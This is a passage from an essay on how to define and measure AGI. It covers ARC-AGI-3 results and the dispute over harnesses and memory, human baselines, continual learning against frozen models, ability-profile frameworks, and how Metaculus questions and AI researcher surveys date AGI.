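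The Foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle. It cites a variant of one game, tr87, on which Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University, although the model received the same kind of grid both times. But the Duke harness let the model write programs to analyse its record of the game, which could also make up for poor perception. The grids therefore contained enough information, but the model may not have been able to read them easily unaided.

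Scores stayed very low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. Opus 5 sometimes translated a game into algebra, for example by writing equations for reflections. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same semi-private games.

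### Is memory part of the system?

ARC Prize initially gave models almost no harness, on the grounds that a general intelligence shouldn't need outside help with a new task. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this set-up deprived GPT-5.6 Sol of its memory. The model reasons privately before it replies, and the official software deleted that reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

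OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a record that gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced a sixth as much text, partly because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In a reply that The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, he rejected harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer. ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra in two ways. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning between moves and uses compaction.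 The results, by how much reasoning the testers told the model to do, were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness, noting that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. This result could equally mean that the Standard harness prevents the model from using what it has already worked out, so the extra effort goes into working it out again. The costs fit this explanation, since at maximum effort the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run $26,098.

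One argument for the Standard harness is that it treats all companies alike. ARC Prize can also read the notes that a model keeps there, whereas outsiders can't read OpenAI's preserved reasoning. Writing useful notes is also a valuable ability. A bookkeeper who goes on leave, for example, has to tell her replacement what he needs to know. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

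Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports another objection, that rival developers have no access to the Provider Adapter. This would be a serious problem for using the 99.9% to rank companies. The article also describes suspicion about a draft announcement that gave 98.6% before OpenAI published 99.9%. Those numbers match the scores at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI most likely switched to the best of six runs. That is a little flattering, but it changes hardly anything because the lowest of the six is 96.7%.

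The case for including memory is stronger when the comparison is with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they kept their thoughts from one move to the next, so they could remember why they had pressed a key and what they planned to do. Someone who forgot all this every few seconds would presumably do badly at the games, and we wouldn't conclude that she was a slow learner. Learning from experience requires keeping something from it, so a test that removes most of a system's memory partly measures how well the system copes without memory.

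Other harnesses supply more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. They report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both older than Opus 5. ARC Prize has not verified this, and the score benefits from rerunning games that went badly and keeping the better result. It also partly reflects the work of the people who designed Schema, since they provided a good part of the method for learning the games. Strands Agents makes a similar claim for Opus 5 with its own software in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*.

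A harness can reasonably count as part of the system if it only lets the model remember what it has learned, but not if it gives the model a method for learning. By that standard, the Provider Adapter belongs to the system and Schema doesn't, at least until a model chooses such a method by itself. This distinction matters less to an employer, who can buy the model and the method together.

The difference also shows up when the task changes. The Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the other public games. The results were extremely uneven. Opus 4.6 did very well on some games but scored 0% on one called bp35, both with and without the Duke harness. Memory, by contrast, should be useful for almost any long task.

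### How well do people do?

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, averaging about half as many. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, called this effectively human parity in a statement that OpenAI published. But human parity could mean several things, because people differ greatly in how well they play these games.

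The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, in which 145 of 342 plays (42%) reached the end. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 12 finished one called sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

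OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48%. This estimate apparently covers the public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, still below the average tester. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the semi-private games, which are harder for people as well. The average tester would presumably score less than 48% on those, so Astra probably did better than them even with the Standard harness.

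The average score may be very different from the median. Ten people played the public game ft09, which has six levels. Four completed all of them, and the other six completed 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Under the weighting rule, completing three levels earns at most 29%, and completing two earns at most 14%. The median score, halfway between the fifth and sixth highest, was therefore at most about 21%, while those who finished may have scored close to 100%.

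*momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between human and AI scores at the launch "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their method to get a striking result. The criticism is partly fair, because the Foundation discarded games that fewer than two people could finish and took the baseline for each level only from people who completed it. This guaranteed that people as a group would get 100%. But the Foundation didn't design the models' failure in the same way. If the average tester scored 48% and the best model 0.50%, there was still a large gap to explain.

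A perfect score is thus a much higher standard than the median human. To get one, a system must finish every game about as efficiently as the typical person who finished it, and probably no individual could do that. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". If "a human" means whichever human is good at the skill, this definition has the same flaw as one that requires the abilities of both Einstein and the best translator.

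In hiring, one can avoid most of this trouble by comparing an AI with the median practitioner, but a game that nobody has seen before has no practitioners. That leaves the general population, whose median score is low, and the people who succeeded, whose median is high. If the median-human standard is taken literally, the passing score on most of these games would be somewhere below half of the available points. Opus 5 might well have passed in July 2026, before Astra got its near-perfect score in September.

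The low human scores may also understate what people can learn. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20. They received well over $100 for attending and only $5 for each game they finished, and many may therefore have given up on games they could have worked out. The Foundation excluded the people who made the least effort, but a definition based on what people can learn should arguably use players with a better reason to persist.

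*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) provides some independent evidence that people can learn the public games. It collected 144 successful runs from 64 paid participants, who played online while speaking their thoughts aloud. Because it reports only successes, it can't show how often people fail. But it does offer a way to compare how people and models form and revise their ideas, which can't be done by counting actions.

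### What a perfect score leaves out

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this when Astra got one, calling the result meaningful progress but writing that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike many real-life tasks, the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they respond to the same action in the same way every time.

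Earlier in the year, ARC Prize had presented its human data as proof that AGI didn't yet exist. That is compatible with its later caution, because a machine that can't learn something people can learn doesn't meet the Foundation's definition, but a machine that matches people in one kind of game may still fall short of them in other tasks.

It therefore matters whether the improvement carries over to other unfamiliar tasks. The Decoder describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. Anthropic could have done such training, since the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public before it developed Opus 5, but neither Ning nor The Decoder can show that it did. ARC Prize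 instead credits better reasoning. Both explanations may be true, and the same question arises about Astra.

Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. A definition of AGI that includes a price limit might exclude a system even if it learns with fewer actions than people.

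The largest omission in ARC-AGI-3 is learning over long periods. People who finished a game took a median of about eight minutes. A player has to remember what she learned on one level to solve the next, but the rules of one game don't help with another, because the designers made the games as different from each other as they could. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and its notes last only until the game ends. ARC-AGI-3 thus measures in-context learning, and a model that can't learn continually could still get a perfect score.

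Testing continual learning requires a long series of tasks in which earlier experience helps with later ones. For example, an accounting firm could give an AI system one client's books for 60 working days, with corrections from a manager every evening. An identical copy would do the same work but lose its memory each night. Suppose both handle 80% of entries correctly on the first day, and on the last day the system with memory gets 92% right and the copy 81%. The copy's one-point gain suggests that the work became slightly easier, and the 11-point gap between the two is what the system gained by remembering.

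Without the copy, the firm could mistake a system that started at 92% and stayed there for one that had improved to that level. The steady system would have been more useful all along, but it would have learned nothing. The firm should also retest the system on some entries from the first week, because it may forget old rules while picking up new ones. Newly hired bookkeepers could do the same work for comparison. If they rose from 60% to 92%, they would have gained far more than the AI, even though both finished at the same level.

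OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol resembles a very short version of this test, since it compared the same model with and without much of its memory. Keeping old reasoning and summarising it worked well over minutes. Over months, a system would have to summarise its summaries many times, and might lose details that matter only once a year. It might also write down something false and keep relying on it. A 60-day test would expose such problems, but it can't be shortened much if people are to take it under the same conditions.

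## Can a system meet one definition and fail the other?

A firm may be very happy with a bookkeeping system that does good work from its first day and never learns anything. Such a system would meet the median-worker definition but fail the learning definition. Systems fall into four groups, depending on whether a firm could hire them today and whether they can learn any task as people can.

| | Can learn any task, as people can | Can't learn new tasks |
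|---|---|---|
| Hireable today | A bookkeeper who could retrain as a translator | A frozen system that already knows nearly every remote job |
| Not hireable today | A brilliant student on the first day of her first job | Deep Blue |

To be the co-worker Altman described but still fail the learning definition, an AI would have to do more than the bookkeeper, who can be hired for only one job. Deep Blue fails both definitions because it can only play chess.

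The definitions conflict in the other two cases. Suppose a developer trains a system on nearly every remote job and then freezes it. It keeps books, drafts contracts and translates from Korean as well as the median practitioner. But when a new tax form comes out, it fills in the form wrongly and repeats the mistake the next day, however often someone corrects it. Sutskever's super-intelligent 15-year-old has the opposite problem. An AI like that wouldn't know what an invoice is on its first day, but it might master bookkeeping within a few months.

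Whether the frozen system or the learner is worth more depends on how fast the work changes. In this invented example, the frozen system handles 95% of a firm's work at the start, and 2% of what it can do goes out of date every month. The learner starts at 20% and closes a fifth of its remaining gap to 95% every month, while keeping up with the changes.

| Months after hiring | Frozen system | Learner |
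|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 20% |
| 6 | 84% | 75% |
| 12 | 75% | 90% |
| 24 | 58% | 95% |

The learner's monthly output overtakes the frozen system's in the eighth month, but its total output takes 22 months to catch up. If only 0.2% of the work went out of date each month, catching up would take more than five years. So a firm whose work changes slowly could reasonably prefer the system that never learns.

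### Does hiring presuppose learning?

In a June essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel explained why he doubts that anyone could employ the frozen system in most jobs. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools that use language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write. These short tasks, with text as both input and output, should suit the models perfectly, but he rated their work five out of ten. It bothered him more that he had no way to improve them. A model drafting an essay with him would begin to adapt to his taste after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, then lose that adaptation when the session ended.

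Patel's human editors became extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He concludes that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence. A model may do many parts of a job tolerably well and still be unable to hold it.

He compares instructing a model to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will learn the instrument this way, however good the notes become.

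Patel returned to the subject in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, with the example of a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained to solve it. Patel agrees, but says it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. The biologist is valuable because nobody has to build such pipelines for her.

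Patel's own definition of AGI in that essay requires a system to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. This is similar to the median-worker definition but stricter, and it doesn't mention learning. He argues, however, that given what jobs actually involve, no system could do this without learning as it works. If he is right, the two definitions still mean different things, but no frozen system will meet the median-worker definition.

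The argument is convincing about his editors but less so about work in general. Firms also hire temps, who arrive with the usual skills and leave before learning much about the workplace. A frozen system is like an endless supply of good temps, useful for some jobs and useless for others.

Missing context also can't explain all of the models' failures. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, replied to the June essay that in most useful tasks, something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back. In software engineering, for example, he said they couldn't yet match what a person does in three hours, and he thought this was usually because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. Results from the Remote Labor Index support his view, since AI systems still fail at most of its freelance projects even though those projects require little built-up context.

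### Reading instead of remembering

The most direct reply to Patel is that a model could read everything an experienced employee knows. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". A model can take in a million tokens (words and pieces of words), which he compared to days or weeks of human reading. He thought this, together with broad training, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure.

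When Patel asked again about video editors, Amodei answered that a capable enough system would watch the earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them, go through the edit history, and ask Patel and his staff questions. It would learn in an afternoon what took the editor six months, and then do the job.

His evidence came from programming. He said some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and users of its coding agent rarely complain that the model lacks a year's experience at their company. He estimated that coding models, which his company sells, give an overall speed-up of 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier. Patel countered with a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but got about 20% less done.

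He also objected that programming is a special case, because the code preserves much of what earlier programmers learned. Amodei replied that a model that reads the code learns what would take a new employee months. Both points seem right, and they suggest that reading can replace experience to the extent that a firm writes things down. For example, a model could learn about every payment from a firm's ledger, but not that the owner hates being phoned about small ones.

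Input length is a further limit. If a bookkeeper's documents and messages come to 30,000 tokens a day, a million tokens cover about 33 working days, and the six months that many employees need to become productive would take nearly four million. Video uses tokens much faster. Patel said users find that models get worse at using very long inputs. Amodei regards this as an engineering problem, because a model trained on short inputs may do badly with long ones.

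GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 removed much of the doubt about whether a model can learn something unfamiliar within a session, at least in small games that people finish in minutes. There is no comparable evidence about learning over six months of work.

### Keeping notes

A model that can't hold six months of work in its input could write notes and read them when it needs them. The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that long inputs, good summaries and detailed documentation will substitute for learning on the job, even if nobody finds a way to update a model's weights safely while it works. It points out that developers already do this to some extent.

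Patel's saxophone comparison, which was meant to show why notes fail, is a little unfair. Each new student in his story starts with no skill, whereas a model that reads the notes already has general skills and needs only what is specific to the firm. A fact such as "this supplier always invoices twice" can be fully written down, but an editor's feeling for when a pause has gone on too long is harder to put into words. Patel has a better example from his own use of a coding agent. After the software condensed a session into a summary, the agent sometimes undid an improvement they had worked hard on, because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

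ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence on both sides. GPT-6 Astra got more than half of the points using only its own notes, but it scored far higher when its reasoning was preserved, which suggests that the notes left out things it needed a few minutes later. Gradient Flow's commentary *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes the longer-term result in deployed systems, where logs and documents pile up but the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

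If notes do work, the frozen system belongs in a different cell. Its weights haven't changed, but the model and its notes together now get better at the job, as the learning definition requires. A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) lists three places where a system can keep what it learns: its current input, an external store and its weights. It proposes testing for improvement without deciding in advance where the improvement has to happen. It adds that keeping information isn't enough, because the system must also revise its beliefs when new evidence arrives. Outdated notes, such as last year's tax rules, could make a system perform worse.

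### Retraining and its limits

The developer can also update the weights from time to time. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, described a gradual version in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Developers would train the models further every week and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from the models' actual work, until better methods replaced this clumsy one.

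In the invented example, retraining every six months would bring the frozen system back to 95% each time and keep it above 84% in between. That works for changes that affect everyone, such as a new tax form. But if half the changes concern only this firm and the developer never sees them, the system will be down to about 75% after two years, even right after retraining.

Patel's ratings, though only one man's impression, fit this pattern. In February 2026 he said that models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips, up from five in June 2025. The developers had improved the models without teaching them anything about his taste, and he still hired people.

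Training a separate copy for each firm would deal with the private half. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why developers have been reluctant to let a model's weights change with every conversation. Malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that developers now test a frozen model before release, and the results may no longer hold if the model keeps changing while it serves users. A firm's own trial has the same problem, because after six months the model will differ somewhat from the one the firm tested. People change on the job too, but a change in one employee doesn't spread overnight to thousands of other offices, as a change in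 a shared model could.

Greenblatt thinks training from experience could resemble human learning, in which a person notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. He says models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each experience, but that these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also expects AI to fully automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. If so, a system that fails the learning definition could still have enormous consequences.

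It is hard for a system to practise at work because it usually gets only one try. An agent that has sent a client the wrong accounts, for example, can't start over. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) propose a system for agents that must learn from a stream of scenarios, each occurring only once, without losing their old abilities. Amodei said in February that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, so even a developer with reason to be optimistic considered it unsolved.

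### Training for every job in advance

The last reply is that models learn badly on the job but don't need to learn there. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that data on white-collar tasks is so valuable and easy to collect that developers could automate these tasks within five years, even if AI made no further progress. Patel thought that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

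In December 2025 he pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if AI models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

Patel also considers the possibility that training even a fast learner once is cheaper than teaching it again in every office. Suppose training a model to use an accounting program costs $1 million, and each firm could otherwise teach it for $50. Training in advance saves money if more than 20,000 firms use the program. It would never save money for work on macrophages that only one laboratory needs. Patel accepts this reasoning for common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job consists of things that only one company needs.

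Some common skills are also hard to practise in advance. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel notes that models have improved much more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop. He suggests one reason is that a thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task at once, each with its own copy of the code, while Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitations of such websites, but doing so takes a lot of work.

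The same essay gives the optimists' best case. Models may need vastly more data than people during training, but the developer pays for that once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how quickly the model learns within a session, and training on many different tasks seems to improve that. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast made a similar suggestion about the December essay and proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training. If they do, training in advance would help models meet the learning definition, rather than just substitute for the ability to learn.

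The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply, as one would expect if broad training teaches models to learn, but practice on similar games may also have contributed. In the workplace tests, models did very well on GDPval, where the request contained what they needed, and badly on GDPx, where they had to find it among thousands of files. That is roughly the weakness Patel predicts, though the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to missing context.

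### A profile instead of a verdict

A third approach measures a system's abilities one by one, so the frozen system and the brilliant student get different profiles. This is attractive because AI ability is so uneven. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this unevenness is a problem for any definition with a single threshold. A definition that requires expert performance at every task is still coherent, but a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to meeting it or very far away, depending on what is in the other 20%.

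For example, suppose a job draws on ten abilities, a system has eight of them, and each task needs three of the ten, chosen at random. The system could do only 47% of the tasks, compared with 80% if each task needed just one ability. But if the two missing abilities were singing and recognising melodies, lacking them wouldn't affect its work at an accounting firm.

Unevenness also occurs within a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question perfectly and then give a confident but wrong answer to a very similar one. A model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because the user can't tell which answers to trust.

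The best-known profile is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an AGI score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The table gives the points out of ten on each ability for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

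| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system and dispute the grades. To test long-term memory storage, someone might ask the system about the plot of a film she showed it last weekend, or have it format a balance sheet to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero in this category. Retrieval, a separate ability, is accessing stored knowledge quickly and without making things up. Both models were quick, but they made up too much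 to get any points for accuracy.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed no model newer than GPT-5, although later systems have improved greatly at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The zero for memory storage is now the more interesting result, because Patel's editors have that ability and his models lacked it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call long inputs and search tools "capability contortions", strengths that developers use to make up for missing abilities. A long input makes up for missing long-term memory at great expense, and they think it won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Amodei's reply to Patel also relies on long inputs. An employer wouldn't mind how a system remembers as long as it does, so the dispute is about how well long inputs can replace long-term memory.

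### What the average hides

The total score can be misleading. A system with nine points in every ability scores 90%, but so does one with ten points in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage, a deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities.

On this scale, storage is worth ten points, and adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, is worth only one. A system with neither could still score 89%, so the frozen system could come close to AGI while failing the learning definition.

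Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would penalize gaps more. The system with nines everywhere would still get 90%, while the one with amnesia would get zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would also get zero, which would hide all the progress between them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no agreed way to combine human abilities into a single level, and a system's score can change greatly between these two formulas.

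Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They measure what well-educated people can generally do, not the special knowledge of an occupation, and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. If a job needed only reading, mathematics and reasoning, in equal parts, GPT-5's scores for those abilities would average 90%. If the job also needed long-term memory storage, the average would fall to 68%, and in practice the model might be useless for it.

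### Tests made for people

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of testing people. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition, but they also cite critics, including Canivez and Youngstrom, who challenged it in 2019 on empirical, clinical and policy grounds.

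Two of the psychologists the theory is named after disagreed about its structure: John Carroll placed a single general intelligence above the broad abilities, while John Horn denied that general intelligence existed. Psychologists also dispute how much information the separate scores add, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

Applying the theory to machines creates a more serious difficulty, because a model can have one ability without the others that accompany it in people. People need to store new information to learn calculus, so a student's good mark in calculus is also evidence that she can remember what she is taught. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storage. Factor analysis also finds only abilities in which people differ, so it can miss abilities that nearly everyone has but a machine may lack.

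The equal weights don't come from the theory either, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. A deaf accountant would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, though deafness doesn't make her less generally intelligent. Few well-educated adults would score 100%, because that requires mastery in all ten areas.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives a reason to keep looking for separate abilities. Its hypothesis is that a few missing abilities, such as updating one's knowledge and monitoring one's own thinking, cause many of the scattered failures that make AI look jagged. A student who gets a D can realise that she has been putting off her work and try harder, but a model may have all the feedback it needs and carry on as before. If the hypothesis is right, a good profile of a system's abilities would predict where it will fail.

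Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They profile a system across ten faculties without combining the results into a total score. One faculty is learning, which has separate entries for learning by watching others, by practice, and from reward and punishment. Another is memory, which includes remembering to do something at the right moment and forgetting what is out of date. A system that can't take in a new tax rule has a learning problem, but if it takes in the rule and forgets it within days, the problem is memory.

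They want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, regardless of how its memory works. A frozen model that keeps good notes could therefore do well on both faculties. They admit that this makes some tests hard to interpret, since a system that can search the web doesn't have to remember historical facts.

The paper by Burnell and colleagues shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. In March 2026, they announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties that most lacked good ones, including learning.

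## How much do forecast dates depend on the definition?

Recent forecasts of something like AGI give dates from 2028 to 2098, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they answered questions about very different events. A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules for when a question counts as answered, and these rules amount to a definition of AGI. The dates below are medians, meaning forecasters think the event is as likely as not to have happened by then.

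### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people predict events and earn points for accuracy. Its easier question about AGI concerns the first "weakly general AI". In an older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a single unified system has to meet four criteria:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition.
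- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test. It must work from images of the pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

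A "unified" system must be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress in the game, which excludes a bundle of separate programs. The question describes all four criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person, which is doubtful, since three quarters of the students who take the SAT score below the 75th percentile.

AI may have met most of these criteria already. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that only the video game was left in February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT. His count is generous, because the question requires one system to do everything. GPT-4's training data also probably included at least ten SAT exams, since it covered much of the internet, though outsiders can't check.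 But Mollick is probably right that lack of ability is no longer the main obstacle to meeting the first three criteria.

The game is the only one of the four that tests learning, and it does so imperfectly. Montezuma's Revenge came out in 1984, and players have posted guides to it online, so a language model might navigate it partly from memory.

In July 2026 the median forecast for this question was that someone would demonstrate the required abilities in August 2028. They are an odd combination, and the demonstration could come well after a system first has those abilities, because a developer has little reason to remove SAT exams from a model's training data just to qualify. The question could also resolve before a system has them, because the older version accepts a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria.

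Metaculus's harder question concerns the first "general AI system", which again has to be unified. Its criteria are:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to unmask it and can send text, images and audio.
- It controls a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.
- It answers at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a broad academic test, and 90% on average.
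- It solves 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews at the first attempt.

Current language models are good at academic questions and short programming problems, so the forecast date probably depends mostly on the robot and the long Turing test. A system that could do any remote job but couldn't control a robot would be the co-worker Altman described, but it wouldn't meet all four criteria. A system that did meet them might be unable to keep a company's books for a year.

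The median date for the harder question hardly moved while AI improved a great deal. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) gave July 2032 in August 2025, a copy on the Longterm Wiki gave September 2032 in March 2026, and the figure in July 2026 was October 2032. Progress in reasoning may not have changed forecasters' minds about the model car requirement. A shift of three months also means little given their uncertainty. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance of arrival by November 2027 and a 75% chance by December 2041.

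### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

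The median was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The same gap appears in all four surveys:

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away. The last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newest survey. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate most of the systems that now lead the benchmarks. It sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that AI Impacts samples from.

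The gap is hard to justify. An occupation is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042 should give at least a 50% chance that they will be able to do every occupation by then.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be replaced. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" didn't bring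 to mind.

Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. This can't be the whole explanation, because the jobs they most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, followed by science and then healthcare. The respondents were AI researchers, so they may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate.

Respondents may also have estimated when employers would actually replace people, even though the question told them to ignore adoption. Even a review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, makes this mistake when it says the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

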